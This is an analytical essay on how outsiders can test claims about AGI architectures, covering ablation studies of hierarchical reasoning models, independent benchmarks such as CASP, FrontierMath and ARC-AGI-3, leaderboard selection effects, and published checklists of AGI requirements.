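Researchers can damage part of a finished system or train a new system without that part. The two experiments can give opposite answers. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, erased the slow module's state while a trained HRM was solving Sudoku puzzles, and the share of cells it filled in correctly fell by 19.3 points. Yet a transformer with a single state and a refinement loop, trained from the start without any hierarchy, solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. The trained HRM relied on its slow module, but another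 system could learn the task without one. Training a new system without the part is therefore better evidence of whether the idea caused the result.

Information inside a system can also be irrelevant to its success. Rodrigues and Kang could read facts about a puzzle from HRM's internal state with about 90 per cent accuracy, such as whether a row broke the rules. But removing the patterns that carried this information did no more harm than removing random ones. A similar caution applies to the developers' comparison with the brain. Wang and colleagues found that the slow module's activity varied in about three times as many dimensions as the fast module's, and the corresponding ratio in mouse cortex is about 2.25, but they acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

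Retraining a model without a component can also mislead, because it measures only how much that particular design depends on the component. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with one state instead of two, its Sudoku score dropped by 15.5 points, which seemed to show that it needed both. But *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a single-state model that matches TRM in size and compute and beats it by 3.8 points. Some of the numbers in that model's state change quickly and others slowly, and it reads its answer only from the slow ones.

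Glass and colleagues think that forcing information through a slow channel stops the network from memorising its training puzzles. If they are right, HRM's developers had part of a good idea, but the idea doesn't require two modules or an analogy with planning. Whether the claimed idea caused the result then depends on how broadly the developers stated it.

Interactions between features make it hard to divide the credit among them. Each of the seven rows in Jolicoeur-Martineau's main ablation table shows TRM with one feature of HRM roughly restored. The losses in accuracy range from 1.3 to 30.9 points and add up to 79, but the total difference between TRM and HRM is 32.4. If the features had acted independently, the sum of the losses would have been about the same as that difference.

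Ablation can also make useful components look useless. Suppose a system scores 80 with components A and B, 78 with either one alone, and 40 with neither (invented figures). Removing them one at a time suggests that each contributes 2 points, but removing both lowers the score by 40. Cognitive synergy would cause the opposite error, since removing any one of ten components might ruin the system, making each seem responsible for nearly all of the result. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 experiments. A check that needs far fewer is to add the claimed idea to a plain system as well as removing it from the full one. If both experiments show a similar effect, interactions probably don't matter much.

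An idea's effect can also depend on the task. Replacing TRM's attention mechanism with a simpler component raised its Sudoku score from 74.7 to 87.4 per cent, but lowered its score on large mazes from 85.3 per cent to zero. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, an MIT review with the same main title as the original paper, let HRM use its own score to decide when to stop. This raised its Sudoku result from about 55 per cent to over 90. On ARC puzzles, by contrast, ARC Prize had found that the number of passes at test time made little difference.

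### A procedure for outsiders

An outsider who has the code can test the claimed idea in five steps:

1. Run the system several times from different random starting points. If its score moves by 3 points from run to run, a single run that shows a 3-point advantage is worth very little.
2. Test it on hidden tasks, and use enough of them. At a success rate of about 40 per cent, 100 tasks leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way, and 400 leave about 5.
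3. Replace the claimed idea with the plainest standard component, and retrain. The substitute should have the same number of parameters and the same computing budget, and somebody should spend as long tuning it as the developers spent on theirs, since developers tend to choose weak baselines.
4. Vary each of the other ingredients, both with the claimed idea and with the substitute, to fill in a table like the one for HRM.
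5. Train both versions at several larger sizes, and see whether the gap grows, stays the same or closes.

If the code is secret, the outsider can ask the team for the results of the last three steps. The smaller experiments need not cost much. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran the Sudoku experiments on one graphics processor, generally in less than 36 hours each, which a company that has raised money to build AGI can afford.

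### Does the advantage survive at larger scale?

The last step matters most for an AGI claim, because nobody expects a system with 27 million parameters to be generally intelligent. The record of earlier improvements is discouraging. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., Google, 2021) compared many published changes to the transformer in the same code. Most made no meaningful difference, and most of those that helped either were minor or had been developed in that code.

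Their study mainly examined whether improvements carry over to other people's software and tasks. Yi Tay and colleagues looked at model size more directly in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best architecture at one size was not always the best at another.

Small experiments can also make an idea look worse than it is. By one estimate, better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that small-scale experiments that removed key innovations could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain the paper could account for came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with computing power. Many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size.

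The difference between these two kinds of gain grows with computing power. Suppose two new methods each make training 1.2 times as efficient in a small experiment (the figures are again invented). The first method's advantage stays at 1.2. The second's grows by half with every tenfold increase in computing power, so after six such increases it is almost 14. Researchers can't tell the two methods apart from a single small experiment, but they might if they run experiments at three or four sizes.

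In May 2026, Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a larger model with the same kind of nested modules. It is a language model with a billion parameters. The developers' paper, *HRM-Text* (2026), reports better results than the Universal Transformer. The comparison is sensible, but so far it is a self-assessment.

The most favourable outside evidence comes from *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), which compared a hierarchical model with a flat one, a Universal Transformer, at about 1.2 billion parameters. The hierarchical model reached a loss of 4.18 and the flat one about 7.55. A loss of 4.18 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 65 equally likely next word fragments, and a loss of 7.55 to about 1,900.

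A gap that large is suspicious. A flat model with only 474 million parameters reached a loss of 6.40, so the flat design got worse as it grew, which suggests that the larger versions failed to train properly. The particular settings may have caused the failure, since the Universal Transformer trained about as stably as HRM in Sapient's own experiments. If the hierarchical design is easier to train at large sizes, that would be a practical advantage, though a different one from reasoning like a person.

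*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) made a better-controlled comparison, with the same network, number of steps, parameters and training budget in both versions. Adding the hierarchy, which consists of a second state and the fast-and-slow schedule, brought no consistent benefit. Scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks and fell by more than a point on three. The hierarchy also substantially lowered the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

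In that comparison, though, the fast and slow steps shared one network, while HRM-Text uses two. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shared with separate networks on puzzles and similar small tasks, and neither was consistently better. Sapient could still be right about separate networks in large language models. To find out, someone outside Sapient would have to train both versions at several sizes, with the same amount of computation and tuning effort for each.

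## What does independent evaluation add, and where does it fail?

Outsiders often lack the code or the money to retrain a developer's system without its advertised idea, but they can more easily test the finished system. In the study of DNA methods, a developer's own report of a win had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of sound methods and 20 per cent of unsound ones would pass an independent test. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a claim's probability from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

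An outside test is less useful if the developer can influence the result, which it can do without running the test. If it chooses the tasks, it can pick ones that suit its method. If it can see tasks that somebody else chose, it can train on them, or build several versions of its system and keep the one that does best. Whoever runs the test decides how many attempts and how much computing power the system gets, and which harness it uses. A funder can decline to pay for the next test. And a developer that can withdraw bad scores will leave the public with only the good ones, even if every score is accurate.

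Few tests are independent in all these ways, so it is more useful to ask who chose the tasks, who could see them, who ran the test, who paid for it and who could publish the results than to ask whether the test was "independent".

### AlphaFold and a blind contest

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, does well on all five questions. Biologists have run it every two years since 1994 to test programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids, its building blocks. Laboratories that have worked out a shape by experiment, or are about to, give the organisers the sequence before publishing the shape. Teams send in predictions, and assessors who know the teams only by number compare the predictions with the experimental results. The US National Institutes of Health has funded the contest, and the organisers publish everyone's results.

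The main score is based on the share of amino acids that a team places within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four distances from 1 to 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The organisers informally treated a score of 90 out of 100 as comparable with a structure found by experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8 ångströms.

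AlphaFold's result was so good that some organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, tested it on a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. With AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of its old X-ray data in about half an hour.

Because CASP independently tested DeepMind's protein structure predictions, DeepMind's rivals didn't have to trust its own assessment. That is the main benefit an outside test offers a developer with a real breakthrough. But CASP can check predictions against experiments, which give a fairly definite answer for each protein, and laboratories keep producing new results to test against. AGI evaluators lack such a standard and have to decide for themselves what general intelligence includes.

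### o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, built the FrontierMath benchmark from new, unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every other system scored less than 2 per cent and that o3 could get "over 25%" with a lot of computing power, according to BusinessGhana. Epoch AI tested the released o3 the following April and got about 10 per cent, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

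That gap is too large to be due to chance. With 200 or 300 problems, a system that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would rarely score below 19 per cent. But the gap doesn't show that the December figure was false. The released o3 was a different version, which OpenAI had made cheaper and more generally useful, according to Wenda Zhou, an employee quoted by Candid.Technology. Epoch AI had also updated the set of problems, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December.

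ARC Prize had run into the same difficulty. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, it reported that o3 scored 75.7 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it had released was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so the results, even if accurate, may not apply to the model people can use.

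OpenAI also had more influence over FrontierMath than most people knew. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still unfinished, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was free to publish results for any model, an important safeguard. But it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. OpenAI agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to The Decoder.

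When OpenAI announced its score of 25 per cent, it had paid for the test, could see most of the answers, had run the test itself and had decided what to publish. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he believed the score, but that his institute couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

The April test changed who ran the evaluation and who published the result, which was enough to correct the public's impression of o3. But OpenAI still had access to the problems. A developer can benefit from that access without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the best, so even 10 per cent could have been slightly too high.

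### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena seems to avoid this problem because its visitors write the questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

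Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and luck gives their ratings a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 27 draws is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the company would publish a rating about 10 points too high. New votes after publication would gradually correct this error. But if the versions really differ, the company keeps the advantage of having picked the one that Arena's visitors prefer.

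Some companies also received far more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with freely downloadable parameters shared 29.7 per cent. To test whether the extra data helped, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture.

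Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclosed this and acknowledged that running a leaderboard is hard work. They recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from their findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. I think that is a bit too strong, since a user can often tell when a program doesn't run. But few people's everyday prompts would show whether a system is generally intelligent.

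Developers can also revise their own figures after publishing them. When OpenAI launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed five numbers on the announcement page, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. A rival's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8 per cent to 78, then to 83. Not every change favoured Astra, and an executive at another AI company said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The argument over Astra's best-known result, though, was about a test that OpenAI didn't run.

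### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes an action and sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and the aim (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and another 55 for a competition. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt.

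The score depends on how many actions the system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, so a system that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 67 per cent for the game.

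A system could therefore score 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by playing most levels efficiently and failing the rest, so the score is not the share of games solved. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. In September ARC Prize tested Astra on them with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens a long history by summarising it, which OpenAI calls compaction. These are the scores and running costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

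| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helps, but Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. Luck may also have contributed, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

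With the Provider Adapter, the level of reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra appeared. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. In July 2026 the company published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which explains that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept a record of Sol's moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

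When OpenAI then preserved the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products.

OpenAI had an obvious motive to complain, because its rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had recently set a record of 30.2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that record with Sol's 38.3 per cent, but Opus 5 earned its score on the hidden games and Sol on the public ones. OpenAI's complaint was still a good one, and it was easy to check because any customer could turn on the same settings and try the public games.

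ARC Prize had been worried about a different kind of harness, one built around particular games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it. The high score therefore partly measured how well people had prepared the model for games of that kind.

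In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of it. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

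The 62.7 per cent measures how well Astra plays when the only part of its thinking it can keep is its written notes. This is the right score to compare with Sol's 7.8. News reports that compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9 (including one by TNW, as it later admitted) used results from two different tests. But even identical conditions can suit some models better than others. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move in a game and had only brief notes would also play badly, and their score would be poor evidence of how well they normally learn.

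The 99.9 per cent score is for Astra together with OpenAI's memory software. It is a fair test of whether OpenAI has a system that can learn these games, because memory is part of a system's architecture and OpenAI didn't write this software for ARC-AGI-3. The score can't fairly rank Astra against a model without similar software, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. The score is also the best of six results, but the worst was 96.7 per cent, so choosing the best made little difference.

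Which number to use depends on what the developer claims. A test of a product should include whatever memory the product has. But if the developer claims that the model can manage without outside help, part of the 99.9 may come from memory that the model itself lacks.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, before bonuses.

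### Tests wear out

ARC-AGI-3 became much less useful within six months. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. All six of Astra's scores with the adapter are within about 3 points of one another, so even a much better model could hardly score higher. The Standard harness still leaves some room for higher scores, which is another reason to keep using it.

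ARC Prize plans harder tests. It says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so the standard is meant to change as AI improves. A developer could fairly object to being judged by a changing standard, but it can avoid the problem by stating its own definition of AGI before the test.

Hidden tasks can also leak. Companies such as OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, so an evaluator has to send them the tasks. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to keep the data, but it calls the games "semi-private" because some leakage is possible. It looks for signs of a leak by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but its documents disagree about which set is easier. The April paper says the public games are easier, which fits Sol's scores of 13.3 on the public games and 7.8 on the semi-private ones. The testing policy says the semi-private games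 are easier. Until ARC Prize settles this, a gap between the two scores will be hard to interpret.

A developer may be able to make a test's hidden tasks familiar to its model, without seeing them, by training it on enough similar ones. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also warned that developers can generate millions of lookalike puzzles and train on them.

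Some benchmark tasks contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total. If half of those had wrong official answers, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could not have scored above 79 per cent on the original version.

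SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on repairing 500 real software faults, had similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82), the tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had appeared in leading models' training data. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the expected repair can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct repairs. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "flawed" in September.

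### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

Evaluators need money and access, and AI companies can provide both. When ARC Prize announced its verification programme, it also announced that five AI laboratories would sponsor ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, sponsors can't see hidden tasks or delay results, and staff must stay out of decisions about companies in which they have an interest. Outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

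These rules are sensible. But the same policy limits each run to $10,000, and every Astra run in the table cost more. I don't think the extra spending makes the scores less accurate, but an outsider should ask who approved the exception and whether a small developer could get one.

An evaluator can also have reasons to be too harsh. People who built a test to show what AI can't do may be slow to accept that a system has passed it. ARC Prize deserves some credit because it published the 99.9 per cent result on the day Astra launched and admitted that its expectation about efficiency had been wrong.

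### What a score can't show about ideas

Even a faultless evaluation measures only what a finished system does, and systems built on different ideas can get the same score. CASP showed that AlphaFold was accurate, but biologists could not see in detail how it worked until DeepMind published its code and ablations in 2021.

ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reported a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.2 per cent. The company's harness let Opus 5 search a log of the game and write its own programs. This is a vendor's claim, and the test used 25 games, which suggests they came from the easily available public set. But if the claim is roughly right, Astra can master the games with preserved reasoning, and Opus 5 can do it with a text file and ordinary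 programming tools. An outsider therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra contains any important idea that Opus 5 lacks.

Low scores don't reliably identify a missing idea either. Changing two existing settings nearly tripled Sol's score, although the way it lost track of its plans in the official test might have suggested that it needed an undiscovered mechanism for learning from experience. The other 60 points or so may require a new idea, or only more training or another change of settings.

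Outsiders can get some clues by reading what a system writes as it works. Astra invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and planned moves in its notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) was delighted by this, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He also admitted that outsiders did not know how robust the ability was, and complained that we know little about how Astra works.

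I think his second reaction matters more. The notes show that Astra can describe a game in symbols, but they don't show what in its design or training made it do so, or whether its success depended on those descriptions. To find out, somebody would have to change parts of the system and retrain it, as outsiders did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Only OpenAI, or an evaluator it gave internal access, could do that with Astra.

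## Can the missing pieces be listed in advance?

Few outsiders can examine the inner workings of a system such as Astra, but anyone can compare what it does with a list of what general intelligence requires. A team that claims to have most of the architecture must have such a list in mind. But the published lists mainly contain abilities, and a missing ability doesn't necessarily correspond to one missing idea, because an idea may supply several abilities and an ability may need several ideas.

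### Newell's criteria

Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, twice listed 13 conditions that a theory of the human mind should meet. He was frustrated that psychologists kept refining theories of particular experiments without asking whether a mind that worked that way could function. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed his lists into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test. Nine concern what a mind does: it behaves flexibly, works in real time, adapts, uses vast knowledge, copes with a changing world, combines different kinds of knowledge, uses language, is aware of itself, and learns. The other three, which an AGI would not have to meet, concern how a mind develops in a child, how it evolved, and how it runs on a brain.

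Anderson and Lebiere graded their own theory, ACT-R, and "classical connectionism", a family of fairly simple neural networks. They ranked each theory's results only against that theory's other results, so both received the same set of grades: one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". These grades can't show which theory had more of what a mind needs.

They attributed connectionism's low grades to its failure to acknowledge a symbolic level of thought, and those of their own theory, ACT-R, to its researchers not having "as yet" analysed some of the criteria closely enough. By their account, the rival theory lacked a key idea, while their own only needed more work. One commentator complained that they had chosen a weak opponent, and that newer kinds of neural network would have earned better grades.

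In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer warned AGI researchers that they might favour tests that suit their own systems and overrate tools they had helped create.

### A roadmap without a score

After a workshop in 2009, Adams, Arel and colleagues drew up a list for the whole AGI community, published in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Several of them, including Ben Goertzel, had architectures of their own. They adapted their list from one by Robert Wray and John Laird, who develops Newell's Soar architecture. Their version has eight characteristics of the agent, its tasks and its surroundings, and 12 requirements for the architecture, including handling new tasks without reprogramming, representing seven kinds of knowledge, and learning continually from experience.

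One requirement is that the architecture contain a symbol system, which is a mechanism rather than an ability. Anderson and Lebiere had replaced a similar item on Newell's list with the ability to combine knowledge, because they thought he had confused a mechanism with its function. A machine could do everything a person can do and still not meet a requirement that names a mechanism.

Adams and colleagues gave no scores, because they thought a comprehensive and detailed measure was practically impossible. Their goal was a single system that people could teach to do most paid jobs, and they proposed seven test scenarios as milestones. They also repeated Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture may meet some of the requirements but be impossible to extend to the others. A project that meets 10 of the 12 requirements may therefore have to start again to meet the last two.

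### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did give a score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. For example, on-the-spot reasoning gets four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules.

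| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

At least 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, including two for working memory. A model can gain such points without any new idea about intelligence. The official website of Hendrycks and colleagues shows scores for only these two models, and OpenAI released the newer, GPT-5, in August 2025.

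The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, so the group is unlikely to have designed the list to favour one approach. Some authors may still have other interests. Kevin McGrew helped develop the psychological theory they used, and Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI and wants people to take AGI seriously.

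The scores depend heavily on what each heading covers. According to *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory on a standard adult intelligence test, better than 99.9 per cent of people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the original GPT-4 only two points out of ten for working memory. But those were the only two points available for text, and the model lost the other eight on sounds, images and combinations of the two. The results hardly conflict, although they seem to from the headings alone.

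### A framework without results

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 also has ten items, but the list is different. Burnell and Kelly list perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware.

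For each faculty, DeepMind proposes measuring the share of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education that a system outperforms. It would report these scores separately instead of combining them into a total. DeepMind has an interest in how its own models score, but its framework calls for hidden tasks and an independent audit of the tasks and results.

The paper profiles three imaginary systems and no real ones. Burnell and Kelly launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on 1 June 2026. Producing a profile would also require the human sample to take the new tests.

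A profile can also set a higher standard than it seems to. Burnell and Kelly say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The share would be larger because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, but it would still be well under half.

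### Why an average can mislead

If a system has ten faculties that each work 90 per cent of the time, their average is 90 per cent. But if a task needs all ten in turn, and their failures are independent, the system will complete it only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). Each faculty would have to work about 99 per cent of the time for the system to complete the task 90 per cent of the time. Another system, with nine perfect faculties and one that never works, also averages 90 per cent but will never complete the task. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that an AI with 90 per cent overall on their own measure, but nothing for long-term memory storage, would have a kind of amnesia.

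Real systems may do better than 35 per cent. If all ten faculties tend to fail on the same hard tasks, the success rate could be as high as 90 per cent. A system that detects each failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, would complete each step 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 90 per cent. Detecting failures is part of metacognition, which the table does not list as a separate ability.

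*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a total score that gives more weight to weak abilities. It uses the generalised mean of the *n* scores, ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p). When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the lowest scores count for more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (one point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

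This method is better at exposing a serious weakness, but very sensitive to the difference between a tiny score and zero. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15 per cent if its zero for memory storage is replaced with 0.0001 per cent, and about 39 per cent if it is replaced with 1 per cent. No test of memory is accurate enough to tell those two values apart. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores of between 10 and 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That may be a coincidence, since a percentage of puzzles solved has no fixed relation to a percentage of human abilities.

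### Counting the insights that remain

Some people have tried to count ideas directly. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten remained, and the Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecasting model based on counting insights. The model uses a dated list of past insights relevant to AI to estimate how fast researchers find them, and combines this rate with an estimate of the share of necessary insights already found.

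The time remaining depends largely on what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Suppose they have found 100 insights in 70 years (an invented figure) and will continue at the same rate. If those 100 are half of what AGI needs, the rest will take another 70 years. If they are 80 per cent, the rest will take 17.5 years, and if they are 95 per cent, less than four. But an AGI team and its critics disagree about this share, and they can't work it out from the list of past insights.

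A model of this kind also requires assuming that insights are roughly comparable in size and will keep arriving at the past rate. People compile the list in hindsight, so they may overlook recent ideas whose importance isn't yet clear. Faster computers may also make one insight unnecessary or turn an old, impractical one into the solution.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the advances that AGI might still need into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" such as the transformer. They review the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and conclude that AGI needs one standard breakthrough, in continual learning, and that ordinary work can supply the rest. Khoja helped write the definition of AGI they use, and Hendrycks gave substantial advice on the article.

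Khoja and Hiscott have stronger evidence for some abilities than for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, scores rose from 43.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 70.8 for GPT-5, compared with 88.9 for people, so it is reasonable to expect ordinary work to close such a gap. But the best models did only slightly better than chance when tested on whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary work solved that too, because general progress improves many abilities at once. They are assuming that this progress will extend to the missing ability, and no trend yet supports that assumption.

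Khoja puts the chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident. A model could pass that threshold and still have a serious gap, since it could lose all four points for associative memory and score 96.

### Abilities that arrived anyway

Earlier lists of missing pieces have a mixed record. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere ranked using vast knowledge and combining different kinds of knowledge among connectionism's weaker points. Yet broad knowledge became one of the greatest strengths of language models, which are neural networks without ACT-R's explicit symbolic level. In 2012, Adams and colleagues wrote that systems such as IBM's Watson lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. GPT-4 gets full marks for common sense in the table.

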